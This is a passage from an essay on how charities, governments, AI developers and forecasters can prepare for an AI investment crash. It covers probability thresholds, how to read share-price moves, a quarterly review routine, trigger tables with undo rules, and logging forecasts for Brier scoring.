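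A crash seems more likely to help pass laws about debt, jobs and data centres than laws about catastrophic risks from AI. It would also slow AI progress without stopping it. A campaigner could prepare for both outcomes with little effort, but shouldn't postpone other work in the hope of a crash.

### How plans go wrong

Headlines usually forecast a different event from the one a decision depends on. Suppose a charity builds a reserve only if the chance that its donors will lose half their money within a year is above 13%. It would have built one at once if it had used the 97% probability of an AI bubble, and none if it had used Polymarket's 6% chance of a burst, but neither number measures the risk to its donors.

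People who wait until they are sure of a bust may act too late. By the time the four companies' annual capex has fallen by 25%, the companies may have been cutting for nine months, and share prices may have fallen long before that. A charity can't build a reserve after its donors have lost their money. However, precautions taken at a low probability will usually look wasted. When the chance of a bust is 20%, four out of five reserves will go unused, and a board that calls each of those a mistake will eventually stop paying for reserves.

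The third error is to treat a fall in share prices as evidence about the technology. In January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. Leicht calls this an overreaction, and thinks investors underreacted to OpenAI's o-series, which introduced a new way to improve AI by letting it reason for longer. Nvidia's 31% rise when its chief executive returned in November 2026 was also not evidence that AI would advance faster.

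A crash is some evidence that AI progress is about to stall. Suppose a forecaster gives a stall a 20% chance, and thinks a crash is 60% likely if progress is about to stall and 35% likely otherwise. A crash should then raise the forecaster's estimate of a stall from 20% to 30%. Todd wrote that a 50% fall in AI shares might push back his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years. That is close to the two-year delay calculated above for a 25% fall in spending, but spending may not follow share prices. If one share-price crash in four leads to such a fall in spending, the expected delay from lost computing power is only about six months.

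### A review routine

Fixed review dates keep people from reacting to every bad day in the market. The first weeks of March, June, September and December work well because the four largest spenders have published their results by then, and Nvidia usually has too. At each review, the organisation updates the probability of its own event, preferably before reading any commentary, and compares it with the threshold.

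Some events can't wait three months, so each user also needs a few triggers. The levels below are judgement calls.

| User | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Research charity | Donors' main holdings close at least 30% below their peak for 20 trading days in a row | Stop hiring and ask donors to confirm next year's gifts |
| Government | Two of the four companies cut their capex guidance by 10%, with no change of definition or late deliveries | Finish the draft laws and recheck forecasts of electricity demand |
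| AI developer | Oracle's bonds yield two points more than similar bonds for 20 trading days in a row | Sign no new leases until the board has reviewed them |
| Forecaster of AI progress | The computing power of AI chips sold in a year is no higher than in the year before | Recalculate forecasts with slower growth |

Each trigger needs a rule for when to undo the action. The charity might start hiring again once the holdings have spent 20 trading days within 20% of their peak. Without such a rule, a temporary freeze can last for years because nobody wants to be the one who ends it.

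The log needs one line per review, with the date, the old and new probabilities, the evidence and the action. An entry for December 2026 might read: "We raised the chance that donors' holdings halve within a year from 20% to 25% because Nvidia has delayed its accounts. The reserve is already in place, so we took no action." The log should also include reviews that change nothing. Once enough questions have resolved, the organisation can calculate Brier scores for the old and new probabilities. If the old probabilities scored better, the revisions were mostly noise, and the organisation should make smaller revisions.
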